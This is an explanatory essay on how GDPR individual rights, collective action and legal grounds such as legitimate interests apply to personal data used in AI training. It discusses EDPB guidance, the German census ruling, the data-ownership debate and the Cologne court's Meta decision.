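# The limits of individual GDPR rights over AI training data

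## Personal data in AI training and the rights people hold over it

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) is the main European law on the use of information about people. It gives each person rights over data about them, such as the right to obtain a copy, to demand a correction and, in some circumstances, to demand deletion. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now use such data on a very large scale to train models, the systems behind chatbots and image generators. Training software adjusts a model's many internal numbers until the model captures the patterns in a collection of examples, called the training dataset. The trained model is separate from the dataset, so a developer can delete one and keep the other.

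A single dataset may hold material about many millions of people, while each GDPR right belongs to one person and covers that person's data. How much these rights can achieve at that scale is disputed, as is whether European law offers anything else, such as ways for people to sue, decide or negotiate as a group, or to earn money from the use of their data.

### Where training data comes from

Developers take most of a large model's text from the public web, much of it through web scraping, in which automated tools visit websites and extract and store their content. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which the EU's national data protection regulators act together, took public comments on its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) until 30 October 2026. The draft divides the process into four steps. First, the developer sets criteria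 for what to collect and what to leave out. Software then copies the chosen pages into storage. Next, the data is cleaned to remove duplicates, leftover page code and other unneeded material. Finally, the developer discards low-quality content and arranges the rest in a usable format.

Pages copied for AI training from news sites, social media, discussion forums, blogs and public registers contain personal data, including names, pictures, contact details and remarks that point to somebody without naming them. A filter that looks for fixed formats can catch a telephone number or a social security number but will miss a blog post about a neighbour's divorce. A crawler with no collection criteria adds every link it finds to its list of pages to visit, so a short list can grow to cover a large part of the internet, and the developer may then know little about whose data it holds. The people concerned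 usually know even less, and the EDPB notes that some are unaware that data about them is online at all.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a fragment of one), more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Some of the text came from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that many developers reuse, and some came from OpenAI's own crawler, GPTBot. The summary gives the collection period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI says it filters the data to "reduce" personal information, which is a more modest aim than removing it.

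OpenAI published the summary because the EU's AI Act, a separate law, requires one from every provider of a general-purpose model, according to the European Commission's notice on the duty. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review by researchers at Trinity College Dublin, found 39 summaries in early August 2026, judged that about 20 models lacked one, and found no provider that named the specific websites it crawled. OpenAI's September summary also lists only kinds of site, such as research repositories, government resources and "community and general-interest sites", so somebody who wrote on a particular forum in 2015 cannot tell from it whether the crawler went there.

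Platforms that already hold their users' posts do not need to scrape them. *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation* (G'sell, 2025) recounts how Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, suspended in June 2024 its plans to train on European users' data after the Irish regulator objected, and later announced that it would go ahead with adults' public posts. Platforms can also sell access to others. Reddit licenses its users' posts to Google for about $60 million a year, according to *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026).

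Chatbot conversations are another source of training data, and the defaults differ between companies. OpenAI may train on what individuals type into products such as ChatGPT, depending on their privacy settings and opt-outs. Anthropic lists conversations from users who have opted in, conversations that users submit as feedback, and conversations flagged for breaking its usage policy. In both cases the settings belong to the account holder, so when someone asks a chatbot how to support a colleague with cancer, the colleague's data is disclosed too, but the colleague has no setting to change. Health information is special-category data, as is information about religion, politics and sexuality, and Article 9 of the GDPR bars processing it unless an exception applies.

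Developers also license or buy collections that are not on the open web, such as news archives, books, stock photographs and medical records stripped of names. A licence from a newspaper settles the newspaper's rights in its articles, but not the rights of the people they describe, who were not party to the deal. Synthetic data, which one model generates to train another, only partly avoids this problem. *AI Meets the GDPR* (2025), a chapter from Cambridge University Press, calls it a workaround, since the generating model itself had to learn from personal data and its output can still reveal details about people who stood out in the original dataset.

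### What the GDPR covers and who applies it

The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, before generative AI existed in its present form, and it has applied since May 2018. Its drafters did not tie it to any particular technology. It governs the "processing" of personal data, which includes collecting, storing, organising, consulting and erasing it, so scraping a page that contains someone's name counts as processing.

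Personal data means any information, including opinions, relating to an identified or identifiable living person. It need not be private. Published information is still covered, and posting something on an open web page does not amount to consent to its use for training. A person is "identifiable" if anyone could identify them by means reasonably likely to be used, taking account of cost, time and available technology. *AI Meets the GDPR* illustrates this test with the *Breyer* case, in which a website operator had stored visitors' changing IP addresses, the numbers that identify a connection to the internet. The operator could not name the visitors by itself, but German law allowed it to seek the missing information through the internet provider, for instance in criminal proceedings after a cyberattack. The EU Court of Justice held that this was enough to make the addresses personal data.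 For the same reason, a dataset often remains subject to the GDPR after names are replaced with code numbers. The GDPR does not cover truly anonymous information or information about companies or the dead.

The GDPR applies well beyond Europe's borders. Under Article 3, it covers any organisation with an establishment in the EU that processes personal data in the course of that establishment's activities, wherever the processing takes place. It also covers organisations with no EU establishment if they offer goods or services to people in the EU, free or paid, or monitor those people's behaviour there. The nationality of the people whose data is processed does not matter. The large developers mostly fall under these rules with little dispute; OpenAI, for example, names a Dublin company as the provider of GPT-6 Astra. The position is less clear for a firm that scrapes European websites from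 abroad and has neither an office nor customers in the EU, because the GDPR covers it only if its scraping amounts to monitoring behaviour.

The data subject is the person the data is about. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and it carries most of the legal duties. Identifying the controller in AI training can take some work. According to the EDPB's analysis, a contractor that scrapes data on a developer's instructions is generally a "processor", and the developer is the controller. But when a developer reuses a dataset that another organisation scraped for its own purposes, each is in principle the controller of its own part of the processing. If ten developers reuse one scraped dataset, a person whose data is in it may have to deal with eleven controllers, the ten developers and the organisation that scraped the data.

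Each member state has at least one supervisory authority, such as France's CNIL. These independent regulators handle complaints, investigate, and can order changes or impose fines. Where a company operates across borders, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment takes the lead, although data subjects can still complain to the authority in their own country. The EDPB brings the authorities together, publishes guidelines and settles disputes between them with binding decisions. Its guidelines are not strictly binding, but they have considerable influence in practice. The EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg is the final authority on what the GDPR means.

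### The rights in Articles 13 to 22

The table gives the law as it stands in December 2026. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus, which is still under negotiation. Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) marks up the proposed amendments against the existing text.

| Article | Subject | What it means for the data subject |
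|---|---|---|
| 13 | Information, when the data comes from the person | The controller must say who it is, why it wants the data and on what legal ground. |
| 14 | Information, when the data comes from elsewhere | The controller must give similar details and name the source, normally within a month; a public notice can suffice if contacting people is impossible or disproportionate. |
| 15 | Access | A person can ask whether a controller holds data about them, and obtain a copy. |
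| 16 | Rectification | A person can have wrong data corrected and incomplete data completed. |
| 17 | Erasure | A person can demand deletion on certain grounds, for example that the processing was unlawful. |
| 18 | Restriction | A person can freeze the use of data, for example during a dispute about its accuracy. |
| 19 | Notification | The controller must pass on corrections, deletions and restrictions to those who received the data, where feasible. |
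| 20 | Portability | A person can take data they provided to another service, in machine-readable form. |
| 21 | Objection | A person can demand, for reasons particular to them, that certain processing stop. |
| 22 | Automated decisions | A person can refuse to be subject to significant decisions made by machine alone, with exceptions. |

The CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024) adds the right to withdraw consent under Article 7. The CNIL considers that people must be able to exercise their rights over training datasets and over any trained model that does not count as anonymous.

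Some GDPR rights apply barely or not at all when developers train AI on scraped data. Private developers who scrape the web usually rely on legitimate interests, the legal ground in Article 6(1)(f) that allows processing without consent if the data subject's interests do not outweigh the controller's. The right to portability does not apply to processing on that ground. The right to object does, and people often call it an opt-out for that reason, but the controller may refuse if it can show compelling reasons to continue. Article 22 concerns automated decisions about a person, so it applies to the use of a finished model and hardly at all to training. Most people in a scraped dataset therefore have rights to information, access, correction, restriction, objection and, on certain grounds, erasure. If a controller ignores a request, the data subject can complain to a supervisory authority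 or go to court, and can claim compensation for any damage caused by an infringement.

### Acting alone, acting together and trading

The GDPR consistently describes these rights in the singular. "The data subject" may obtain, object or receive, and the data is data "concerning him or her". An individual right in this sense is a claim that one person holds against a controller and can choose whether to use.

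In one of the EDPB's worked examples, a developer wants to refine a language model with posts from a closed online group of 5,000 people, whose full names and email addresses appear in the data. The EDPB says the developer should inform each member individually. If it does so and one member successfully objects, the developer removes her posts from the dataset but keeps those of the other 4,999.

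The members could do three things as a group that none of them can do alone. If the developer broke the law, they could sue through an organisation that brings one case for all of them. They could also decide together, for example by vote, whether anyone may train on the group's posts and for what purposes. This requires no wrongdoing, only an arrangement under which one choice covers everyone's data. Or they could bargain through a representative who offers the developer access in return for conditions or money and can credibly refuse it, which works only if the group has something to withhold. All three are called "collective action", but their legal requirements differ so much that a legal system can provide well for one and hardly at all for another.

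Oderinwale and Kazlauskas discuss two kinds of data intermediary, data trusts and data unions. Data trusts are a proposed form of collective governance in which trustees would manage data or data rights for many people. Data unions are trying out collective bargaining, though so far on a small scale. The clearest bargaining success in their survey is that of unionised journalists at *Le Monde*, who secured 25 per cent of the newspaper's revenue from AI licensing. They bargained as an organised workforce, and most people in a scraped dataset do not belong to one.

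In market exchange, people trade data, or permission to use it, for money or something else of value. They can sell individually or as a group, so exchange overlaps with bargaining. But a group may also bargain only over conditions, such as a ban on certain uses, without any payment.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, who work at Open Data Labs and study how developers obtain and price data, argue that laws such as the GDPR give each person a set of rights "without mechanisms for collective action or market exchange". They offer little support for this, citing only a review of the economics of privacy from 2016, the year the EU adopted the GDPR and two years before it began to apply. The claim is also ambiguous. If it means that the GDPR contains no collective provisions, several parts of the law count against it. Article 80 lets non-profit bodies complain and sue on people's behalf, Article 88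 allows collective agreements to set rules for employees' data, and supervisory authorities can investigate a controller, halt its processing and fine it without a request from any individual. If it means that people have no workable way to act together over training data, the text of the law can't settle the question, and the claim has to be tested against the record of lawsuits, enforcement and negotiation.

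## Why the law gives persons rights and not property in their data

The GDPR belongs to a European legal tradition that protects personal data for the sake of the person it describes. If a right protects someone's dignity, lawmakers have a reason to stop her from selling it, and they may never consider how a group could use it. One of the fullest statements of this reasoning comes from a German dispute over a census.

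### From a census to a fundamental right

In 1982 West Germany's parliament passed a law for a compulsory census. *The Right to Informational Self-Determination and the Value of Self-Development* (Rouvroy and Poullet, 2009) reports that the vote was unanimous. Residents had to report details such as their religion, their occupation and how they travelled to work, or face a fine. Officials could check the answers against local population registers and pass individual records, without names, to other public bodies. The Federal Constitutional Court suspended the census in April 1983 (Deutschlandmuseum, *Stop the census! Badge*) and gave its final ruling that December on complaints from thirty people.

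In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983), the Federal Constitutional Court derived a right to "informational self-determination" from two clauses of the constitution taken together, on human dignity and on the free development of one's personality. Under this right, each person can in principle decide how their personal data is disclosed and used. Computers could now store facts indefinitely and combine them into profiles, so the judges held that no personal data could be dismissed as insignificant. They also reasoned that people who don't know what others know about them can't plan freely. Someone who expects the authorities to record who attends a demonstration may stay at home, which the judges considered a loss to democracy as well as to that person. According to Garnett's *Informational self-determination and the semantics of personality*, the ruling gave a constitutional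 foundation to data protection laws that had developed in West Germany since the state of Hesse passed the first in 1970.

The judges refused to give anyone "absolute or unlimited control" over their data, because personal information "mirrors social reality" and so cannot belong to one person alone. Parliament could restrict the right through a clear and proportionate law that served an overriding public interest. The court therefore upheld most of the census, but it demanded extra safeguards and struck down the register checks and most of the transfers between public bodies. It confined its ruling to cases in which the state compels people to disclose data, so the ruling does not directly settle what a private AI developer may do.

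EU law reached a similar position by another route. The Data Protection Directive of 1995 aimed both to protect individuals and to let data move freely between member states, and its legal basis was the EU's power to build a single market. Article 8 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has bound the EU since 2009, then made data protection a separate right. The GDPR's legal basis is a treaty article dedicated to data protection. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent authority that advises EU lawmakers, stressed this change of legal basis in *Opinion 4/2017* (2017). The EU Court of Justice has since described the GDPR as implementing the requirements of Article 8, in a passage quoted in Nolan's *The Individual in EU Data Protection Law* (2023).

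Article 8 gives individuals less choice than the German phrase "self-determination" suggests. It requires data to be processed fairly, for specified purposes, and on the basis of the person's consent "or some other legitimate basis laid down by law". Legislation can therefore permit processing without consent, including on the basis of legitimate interests.

### Three ways to protect an entitlement

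A scheme from American legal theory helps show how far the GDPR is from property law. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) start from an entitlement, which is the law's decision about who wins when interests conflict, such as one neighbour's wish for noise and another's for silence. The law must then decide how to protect the winner, and they distinguish three ways it can do so.

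Under a property rule, anyone who wants an entitlement must buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy it without the holder's agreement, but must pay a sum set by a court or another public body. An entitlement is inalienable to the extent that the law forbids its transfer even between a willing buyer and seller. Calabresi and Melamed also count rules that set preconditions for a valid sale as inalienability. All three kinds of rule can apply to the same house. The owner can refuse a neighbour's offer, the government can take the house for a road at an official valuation, and a sale the owner agrees to while drunk is invalid.

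The GDPR has elements of each, but none of them fits exactly.

| Form of protection | Closest GDPR provision | Where the fit is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| Property rule | Consent, Article 6(1)(a) | The data subject can refuse, but the controller may be able to rely on one of five other legal grounds and never ask. |
| Liability rule | Compensation, Article 82 | The controller pays only for damage from an infringement, and paying does not buy permission to continue. |
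| Inalienability | Withdrawal of consent, Article 7(3), and rights such as access and erasure | The GDPR offers no way to sell these rights or give them up for good, but nobody has to use them. |

Legitimate interests falls outside all three. A developer that can rely on this ground may use the data without agreement or payment. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, the law has given the developer the entitlement to that use, and the data subject keeps a right to object. Supporters of data ownership want to give the entitlement to the data subject instead, so that a developer must ask first and, if the person wishes, pay.

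### Why consent cannot become a firm sale

According to Ducuing's *Data Control or How the GDPR Engages with Data Commodification* (2025), consent is the GDPR legal ground people cite most in connection with data transactions. Suppose a developer pays 1,000 people €50 each for recordings of their voices and relies on their consent to train a model. Article 7(3) lets each of them withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it. If one speaker withdraws a month later, the developer must stop relying on her consent to use her recordings, and she can demand their erasure if no other legal ground applies. Whatever the developer lawfully did before she withdrew stays lawful.

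The developer in this example has bought a permission that lasts only until the speaker changes her mind, whereas someone who sells a bicycle cannot ask for it back a month later. The GDPR has no express rule on whether the speaker keeps the €50 if she withdraws her permission. A careful buyer will pay less because of that risk, and cannot sell a more durable permission to anyone else.

Article 7(4) deals with a different problem, the bundling of consent with a service. A photo-storage app might refuse to open an account unless the user lets it train a model on her pictures, although it can store them without doing so. Anyone judging whether her consent was freely given must take "utmost account" of that condition. Recital 43, one of the explanatory passages that precede the GDPR's articles, goes further and presumes that such consent is not free. The EDPS treats this as a presumption that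 a company could in principle rebut.

How much trade this leaves is open to argument. Castillo Parrilla, in *The Legal Regulation of Digital Wealth* (2021), points out that Article 7(4) does not state whether bundled consent is valid. He argues that, on a strict reading of the recitals, nobody could validly consent to data processing in exchange for goods or services. But he also notes that a marketplace for personal data is not illegal in itself, provided it complies with the GDPR. The law therefore allows some trade in permissions, as long as the person can revoke them. Regulators remain wary even of that. In a 2024 opinion on platforms that charge users who refuse tracking, the EDPB warned that personal data is not "a tradeable commodity", as reported in the Law Society of Ireland's *Personal data is not a tradeable commodity, says EDPB*.

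### The dispute over data as payment

EU lawmakers faced the question directly when they wrote consumer rules for digital services. In December 2015 the European Commission proposed a directive on contracts for digital content, such as films, apps and social media. The Commission wanted to protect people who use "free" services as well as those who pay, so its proposal also covered consumers who "actively" provide personal data as "counter-performance". This is the contract-law term for what one side gives in return.

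The EDPS supported the aim but objected to the wording. It conceded that such a market might well exist, "just like there is, tragically, a market for live human organs", but argued that legislation should not endorse a market for personal data. It also objected on practical grounds. A consumer who pays €10 knows what she has given up, but someone who hands over data cannot tell what a company will do with it. She can also give the same data to another company, and if the contract fails, nobody can easily work out how to refund her. The word "actively" could encourage companies to collect data without asking, since data gathered that way would fall outside the new consumer rules.

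Industry groups disliked the phrase "data as a counter performance" for other reasons. DIGITALEUROPE (2017), which represents technology companies, also urged lawmakers to delete it, but in order to limit the directive to paid content, which would have left users of free services without the new protection. The direct-marketing federation FEDMA (2017) wanted a supplier to be able to end the contract when a consumer withdrew consent, because the supplier would no longer get anything in return. That position is coherent if data is a price, but if consent expresses personal autonomy, ending the contract looks more like a penalty for using a right. The EDPS had advised against adding any rule on the contractual effects of withdrawal that would restrict people's freedom to withdraw.

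The draft report in the European Parliament dropped the term "counter-performance" but kept contracts without a price within the rules, according to Mańko and Monteleone (2017) in *Contracts for the supply of digital content and personal data protection*. The final text, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), takes the same approach. It gives consumers who provide personal data to a trader contractual remedies if the trader's digital service is faulty, unless the trader uses the data only to deliver the service or meet legal requirements. In recital 24, the lawmakers nonetheless declared that personal data "cannot be considered as a commodity". Data protection law prevails if it conflicts with the directive, and national law determines what happens to the contract when a consumer withdraws consent.

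Castillo Parrilla concludes that the lawmakers replaced the disputed terms with their definitions. He thinks the EDPS's position will be hard to maintain for much longer "without outright denial of reality". Lener, writing on Italy's version of the rules, likewise finds that the law accepts the exchange of data for a service but does not treat the data as a price, which leaves serious doubts about the legal nature of what the consumer has done. The compromise helps users when a free app fails to work, but it doesn't help people whose data a developer scraped, since they have no contract with the developer.

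### The case for ownership and the case against it

Public figures sometimes talk as if people already owned their data. Margrethe Vestager said "We all own our data" when she was the EU's competition commissioner. Cofone, who quotes her in *Beyond Data Ownership* (2021), thinks such statements get the law wrong. Academics who favour ownership argue that the law should change to create it. Lawrence Lessig, a US legal scholar, argued that property rights would give people more control because a company would have to negotiate before taking their data. Each person could decide which uses to allow and what to charge, and someone who valued privacy highly could demand more money or refuse.

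Paul Schwartz, another US legal scholar, defended a more restricted kind of property. His model limits what a buyer may pass on to others, gives people a right to leave an agreement, and adds damages and public oversight. It avoids many of the usual objections, but it looks much like data protection law. The right to leave, for instance, is much like the right to withdraw consent under Article 7(3).

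Pamela Samuelson, also writing in the United States, objected that property rights suit personal data poorly because buyers can normally resell what they buy. A patient may be happy for one company to hold her records for one purpose, but horrified to find that it has sold them. There is also a doctrinal obstacle in Europe. An earlier draft of Cofone's article credits Nadezhda Purtova with showing that property in personal data does not fit the meaning of property in European law.

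Cofone's own criticism begins by distinguishing ownership from a property rule, under which companies must obtain consent, usually for a price. He argues that most proposals for data ownership call for this rule rather than the full set of rights that an owner has over a thing. A shopper who "owned" the fact that she had bought a banana still couldn't stop other customers from noticing. People who lack the time to read privacy policies, or the power to change them, would gain little from a property rule, since companies already ask them to click "agree". But Cofone's main argument is that relying on consent alone would defeat the rule's purpose by creating moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else would bear the harm.

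Suppose a woman sells a company the right to use her health records for €100, and the law protects her only by requiring her consent. Once the company pays her, it owes her nothing more, but she still bears the consequences of what it does next because the records are about her. If the company spends money on strong encryption, most of the benefit goes to her and to others in the database, so it has a reason to spend too little. If it sells the records to an insurer, it keeps the profit while she bears the harm, so it has a reason to take too many risks. She cannot easily prevent this by contract, because she has no way of watching what happens inside the company.

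A well-informed seller might try to solve the problem by asking for €500. Cofone replies that a higher price paid in advance compensates her for the company's expected carelessness but doesn't make the company more careful, since it has paid the €500 either way. Higher prices would also reduce demand, and in theory the market could unravel. He thinks this has not happened because people don't understand the risks well enough to charge for them. So a rule meant to increase people's control over their data reduces it over time.

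This argument is theoretical, and Cofone illustrates it with cases but does not measure the size of the effect. It is persuasive against a system that relies on consent alone, but less so against Schwartz's version, which includes damages. It also depends on the seller being unable to monitor the buyer. A large organisation bargaining for many people might be able to insist on audits and financial penalties, which would reduce the moral hazard. Cofone proposes stronger limits on the purposes for which companies may use data, and a right to sue for privacy harm even where the company has broken no privacy statute. The GDPR already has purpose limits, but Article 82 is narrower than the liability he proposes because it requires an infringement.

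Ownership might also give individuals less bargaining power than its supporters hope. Calabresi and Melamed describe a town that wants to turn 1,000 privately owned plots into a park. The park is worth $10 million to the townspeople and the land is worth $8 million to its owners, but the deal can collapse if enough owners hold out for a bigger share of the difference. They have leverage because the park requires their plots. A developer training on millions of people's posts, however, can usually leave out one person who asks for too much, so she can keep her own posts out of training but has little influence over the model.

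### Could a group own the data instead?

A right based on personal dignity weighs against letting patients transfer their medical records outright to a cooperative, even if licensing the whole collection by majority vote might seem to give them a stronger bargaining position. The same reasoning applies to an individual sale. If a member cannot permanently give up control to a developer, she cannot permanently give it up to a cooperative either, and the cooperative would be licensing data that any member could withdraw. If the law did let the majority license a dissenter's records, the cooperative could treat her as what the German judges called "a mere information object".

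It is also hard to decide who the owners are. Cofone gives the example of a group photograph, in which everyone pictured has a claim but they cannot all have the power to exclude the others. Medical records that reveal an inherited disease raise the same problem, because they also describe relatives who never joined the cooperative. The US legal scholar Salomé Viljoen bases a wider critique of data law on such connections between people.

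These objections apply to a group holding the right in place of its members, but they don't show that members cannot use their rights together. Nobody can own another person's capacity to work, which is at least as closely tied to dignity as their data, yet workers bargain collectively over the terms on which they use it. Article 88 of the GDPR, which covers collective agreements about employees' data, supports part of this comparison. In the 2019 directive, the European Union's lawmakers denied that data is a commodity and also called, in recital 79, for organisations that protect consumers' contractual and data protection rights to be able to bring proceedings.

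Even the census judgment gives only limited support to the idea that one person's refusal must always prevail. The Federal Constitutional Court allowed a parliamentary majority to make every resident answer the census, including objectors, as long as the law had a sufficient public purpose and proper safeguards. The court also valued the right to informational self-determination partly because people need it to take part in collective activities such as assemblies and citizens' initiatives. Its reasoning therefore rules out treating people's data as the group's property, but leaves a legislature some room to create procedures for collective decisions.

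The GDPR has no procedure for the people in a training dataset to vote on its use. Nolan argues that the individual's central place in EU data protection law reflects particular traditions and political positions and was "not inevitable", which fits the view that the drafters could have provided for collective decisions. People can still coordinate voluntarily under current law, though it is uncertain how far they can delegate their rights to a representative. A vote that bound those who disagreed would need new legislation, and legislators would have to justify overriding the dissenters' choice, as the German parliament had to justify its census.

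## How training becomes lawful without consent

A developer can train on people's data without asking them, and often without their knowledge, if it has a good enough reason. Consent is only one of the GDPR's six legal grounds for processing personal data, and it works poorly for scraped data because a developer that has copied a billion web pages usually can't reach the people who appear on them. Developers who rely on legitimate interests instead don't have to try consent first, because the GDPR doesn't rank the grounds.

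The main guidance on how this ground applies to AI is the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Irish supervisory authority, which oversees many of the large American technology companies because their EU headquarters are in Dublin, requested it in September 2024, noting that national authorities had no common position. The EDPB adopted the opinion that December. The opinion is meant for regulators investigating particular models and does not declare any company's training lawful.

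### Interest, necessity and balance

A company that wants to train a chatbot on public forum posts can rely on legitimate interests instead of consent only if it meets three conditions. It must have a legitimate interest, it must need the personal data to pursue that interest, and the interests and rights of the people in the posts must not outweigh its own. The company makes this assessment itself before it starts, without involving the forum's members, and a regulator may check it later.

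The interest has to be lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative. The chatbot company should easily meet these conditions, since the EDPB lists developing a conversational agent as an example of an interest that can qualify. A company that stores posts in case they become useful would have more difficulty. The EDPB also mentions intellectual property among the areas of law that regulators may have to consider when assessing lawfulness, so a developer whose copying infringes copyright could lose its legal basis under the GDPR as well.

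The company must next show necessity, meaning that the personal data would serve its purpose and that no less intrusive method would do. If it could build the same chatbot without personal data, it fails this test. The EDPB tells regulators to closely examine the volume of data, so the company may have to explain why it wants ten years of posts instead of two, or why it kept the usernames. In its draft guidelines on scraping, the EDPB suggests that developers consider synthetic data before collecting anything and skip websites that clearly oppose scraping.

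Much depends on how well a less intrusive alternative has to work. The EDPB asks whether it would achieve the purpose "just as effectively". That wording favours developers, who can usually argue that more text makes a better model. But in a footnote the EDPB also cites a stricter view, from Advocate General Poiares Maduro's 2008 advice to the EU Court of Justice in a case about Germany's central register of foreign residents. He thought an alternative need only "perform adequately", even if the more intrusive method worked better. By that standard, a developer might have to accept a somewhat weaker chatbot. An advocate general's advice does not bind the court, and the EDPB did not say which standard it prefers for AI.

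Most of the argument is about the last step, the balancing test. The chatbot's value counts in the company's favor, including any benefit to the people whose data it uses. Against the company, the EDPB counts people's interest in keeping control of their data, the risk that a model will reveal it, and the scale of indiscriminate scraping. It also warns, as the German judges did in the census case, that people may censor themselves if they feel watched.

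People's reasonable expectations matter a great deal here. The EDPB tells regulators to consider whether the data was public, what privacy settings the website offered, whether the person has any relationship with the developer, and whether they know the data is online. A sentence in a privacy policy is not enough to create an expectation. Recital 47 of the GDPR refers to what a person can expect "at the time and in the context of the collection", so the date of collection matters. When a platform collected a film review in 2012, hardly anyone expected it to train a chatbot. But a company that scrapes the same review in 2026 is collecting it anew, and could argue that by now everyone has heard of AI training. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because people can know that companies scrape the web without expecting a company they have never dealt with to take their own posts.

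The EU Court of Justice has been sceptical of similar claims. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, it accepted that improving a product could be a legitimate interest. But the court considered it "doubtful" that this interest could override users' rights when the processing was so extensive and users could not reasonably expect it, especially if the user was a child. The case concerned Meta's collection of data about users' activity for its social network, not the training of a language model, so it strongly suggests how the court might view training but does not settle the question.

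### How an opt-out helps the developer

A company that fails the balancing test can still change the result by adding safeguards beyond what the GDPR already requires. The EDPB lists many. The company could replace real names with invented ones, leave out sites on sensitive subjects, or obey robots.txt, a file in which a website tells crawlers what not to copy. It could wait between collecting the posts and training on them, so that people have time to act, and keep a list of people who do not want their posts scraped. It could also offer an unconditional opt-out before training begins, which is more generous than the right to object in Article 21.

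When a developer relies on consent, each person's agreement makes the use of that person's data lawful. When it relies on legitimate interests, offering everyone an opt-out helps make it lawful to use the data of people who don't opt out, even if very few people know the option exists. The quality of the opt-out therefore matters to people who never use it. If the form is hard to find, it should count for less in the balancing test, and a regulator that checks only whether a form exists will overestimate how much control people have.

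In its opinion, the EDPB leaves regulators to decide, case by case, how much weight to give each safeguard and how many a developer needs. This flexibility is probably unavoidable in guidance that covers both fraud detectors and general chatbots, but it means two careful regulators could reach opposite conclusions about the same dataset.

### The separate problem of sensitive data

A developer whose dataset contains special-category data, such as a scraped post about somebody's depression, needs an exception to the ban in Article 9 as well as a ground under Article 6. Legitimate interests is not one of the Article 9 exceptions, so passing the three-step test is not enough on its own.

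Explicit consent is an exception, but it is as impractical for scraped data as ordinary consent. The more promising exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". The EU Court of Justice reads this narrowly, requiring that the person intended, by a clear affirmative act, to make the information available to the general public. A task force of regulators that examined ChatGPT concluded in 2024 that data does not meet this standard merely because anyone can read it. A politician who announces her party membership on a public page probably meets it, but she has not made her illness public if a friend mentions it on his page.

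In its 2023 Meta ruling, the court made the problem worse for developers. It held that when a controller collects sensitive and ordinary data in one block and can't separate them at the time of collection, Article 9 forbids processing the whole block if even one sensitive item isn't covered by an exception. Taken literally, the ruling would make almost any large scrape of the web unlawful, since no filter catches every sensitive item, such as a remark about a neighbour's religion. The EDPB quoted the ruling in its opinion but chose not to analyse how Article 9 applies to AI models, leaving that question to the courts and the legislature.

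### Meta and the Cologne court

The best-known court test of these rules concerned Facebook and Instagram. In May 2024 Meta began telling European users that from 26 June it would train AI on their posts. The privacy organisation noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, complained to regulators in eleven countries, and in mid-June Meta paused the plan at the Irish regulator's request. The Irish regulator asked the EDPB for an opinion in September, so the opinion arose partly from this dispute.

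In April 2025 Meta announced that it would go ahead with training on adults' public posts and comments and on people's exchanges with its AI assistant, but not on private messages between friends. It sent users notices with a link to an objection form and promised to honour every objection. Training was to start on 27 May.

On 21 May the Irish regulator announced that Meta had responded to its recommendations by improving its notices, making the objection form easier to use, giving people more time, and adding measures to remove identifying details and filter the model's output. The regulator also required Meta to report in October on how well the safeguards were working. It did not stop the training, though it made no formal decision that the training was lawful.

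A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen, had meanwhile asked the Cologne Higher Regional Court for an urgent order against Meta. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before the training was due to begin. Its reasoning followed the three steps. It accepted that training AI was a legitimate purpose. It also accepted that Meta had no equally effective but less intrusive way to achieve it, because the training needed large amounts of data that nobody could reliably and completely anonymise.

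In the balancing test, the judges relied on Meta's safeguards and referred to the EDPB's opinion. Meta would use only posts that were already public and that search engines could find. It had announced its plans well in advance and told users about them in its apps. It would remove direct identifiers such as names, email addresses and postal addresses. Users could also keep their posts out by objecting or by making their profiles private. Given these measures, the court found that Meta's interest prevailed, even though the posts would include information about people who had not written them, including children.

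The court's treatment of sensitive data is the most contestable part of its decision. It applied the exception for data that a person has manifestly made public to what users had revealed about themselves on public profiles. For what they had revealed about other people, it drew on a 2019 EU Court of Justice ruling about search engines. Under that ruling, the ban in Article 9 applies to a search engine only when it examines a request from the person concerned, because it can't check every page it links to. The Cologne judges reasoned that the ban should likewise apply to Meta's training data only after the person asks for the data to be removed.

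That solves the developer's problem by turning a prohibition into something close to an opt-out. A woman whose friend posted about her cancer must now find out about the post, work out that Meta may have trained on it, and complain. The comparison with search engines is also imperfect, because a search engine points to pages that others have published, whereas Meta selects and copies posts to make its own product. But a literal reading of Article 9 would probably forbid the large-scale training that European governments say they want, and courts tend to avoid readings with such drastic results.

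The judges also dismissed a claim under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data from different services without consent. They found no such combination, because Meta would not link a user's Facebook data with that user's Instagram data.

The ruling does not settle the law. The court was deciding an urgent application, so it made only a summary assessment, and the parties had to show that their facts were plausible rather than prove them in full. The organisation could not appeal further within the urgent proceedings, but courts hearing a full case and courts in other countries do not have to follow the decision. The EU Court of Justice, which could give a binding answer, was not involved.

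It also helped Meta that it had accounts for most of the people concerned, because it could notify them and give them a way to opt out. A company that scrapes forums from outside cannot reliably do either. The argument that people had a fair chance to opt out is therefore much weaker for such a company, even if the rest of the Cologne court's reasoning is right.

### The attempt to write AI into the GDPR

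In its Digital Omnibus of November 2025, the European Commission proposed a new Article 88c to deal with the uncertainty. The article would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. According to dig.watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, developers would still have to show necessity and pass a balancing test. They would also have to limit the data they used, be open about it, and give people an unconditional right to object. A change to Article 9 would create an exception for sensitive data that remained in a dataset despite efforts to keep it out.

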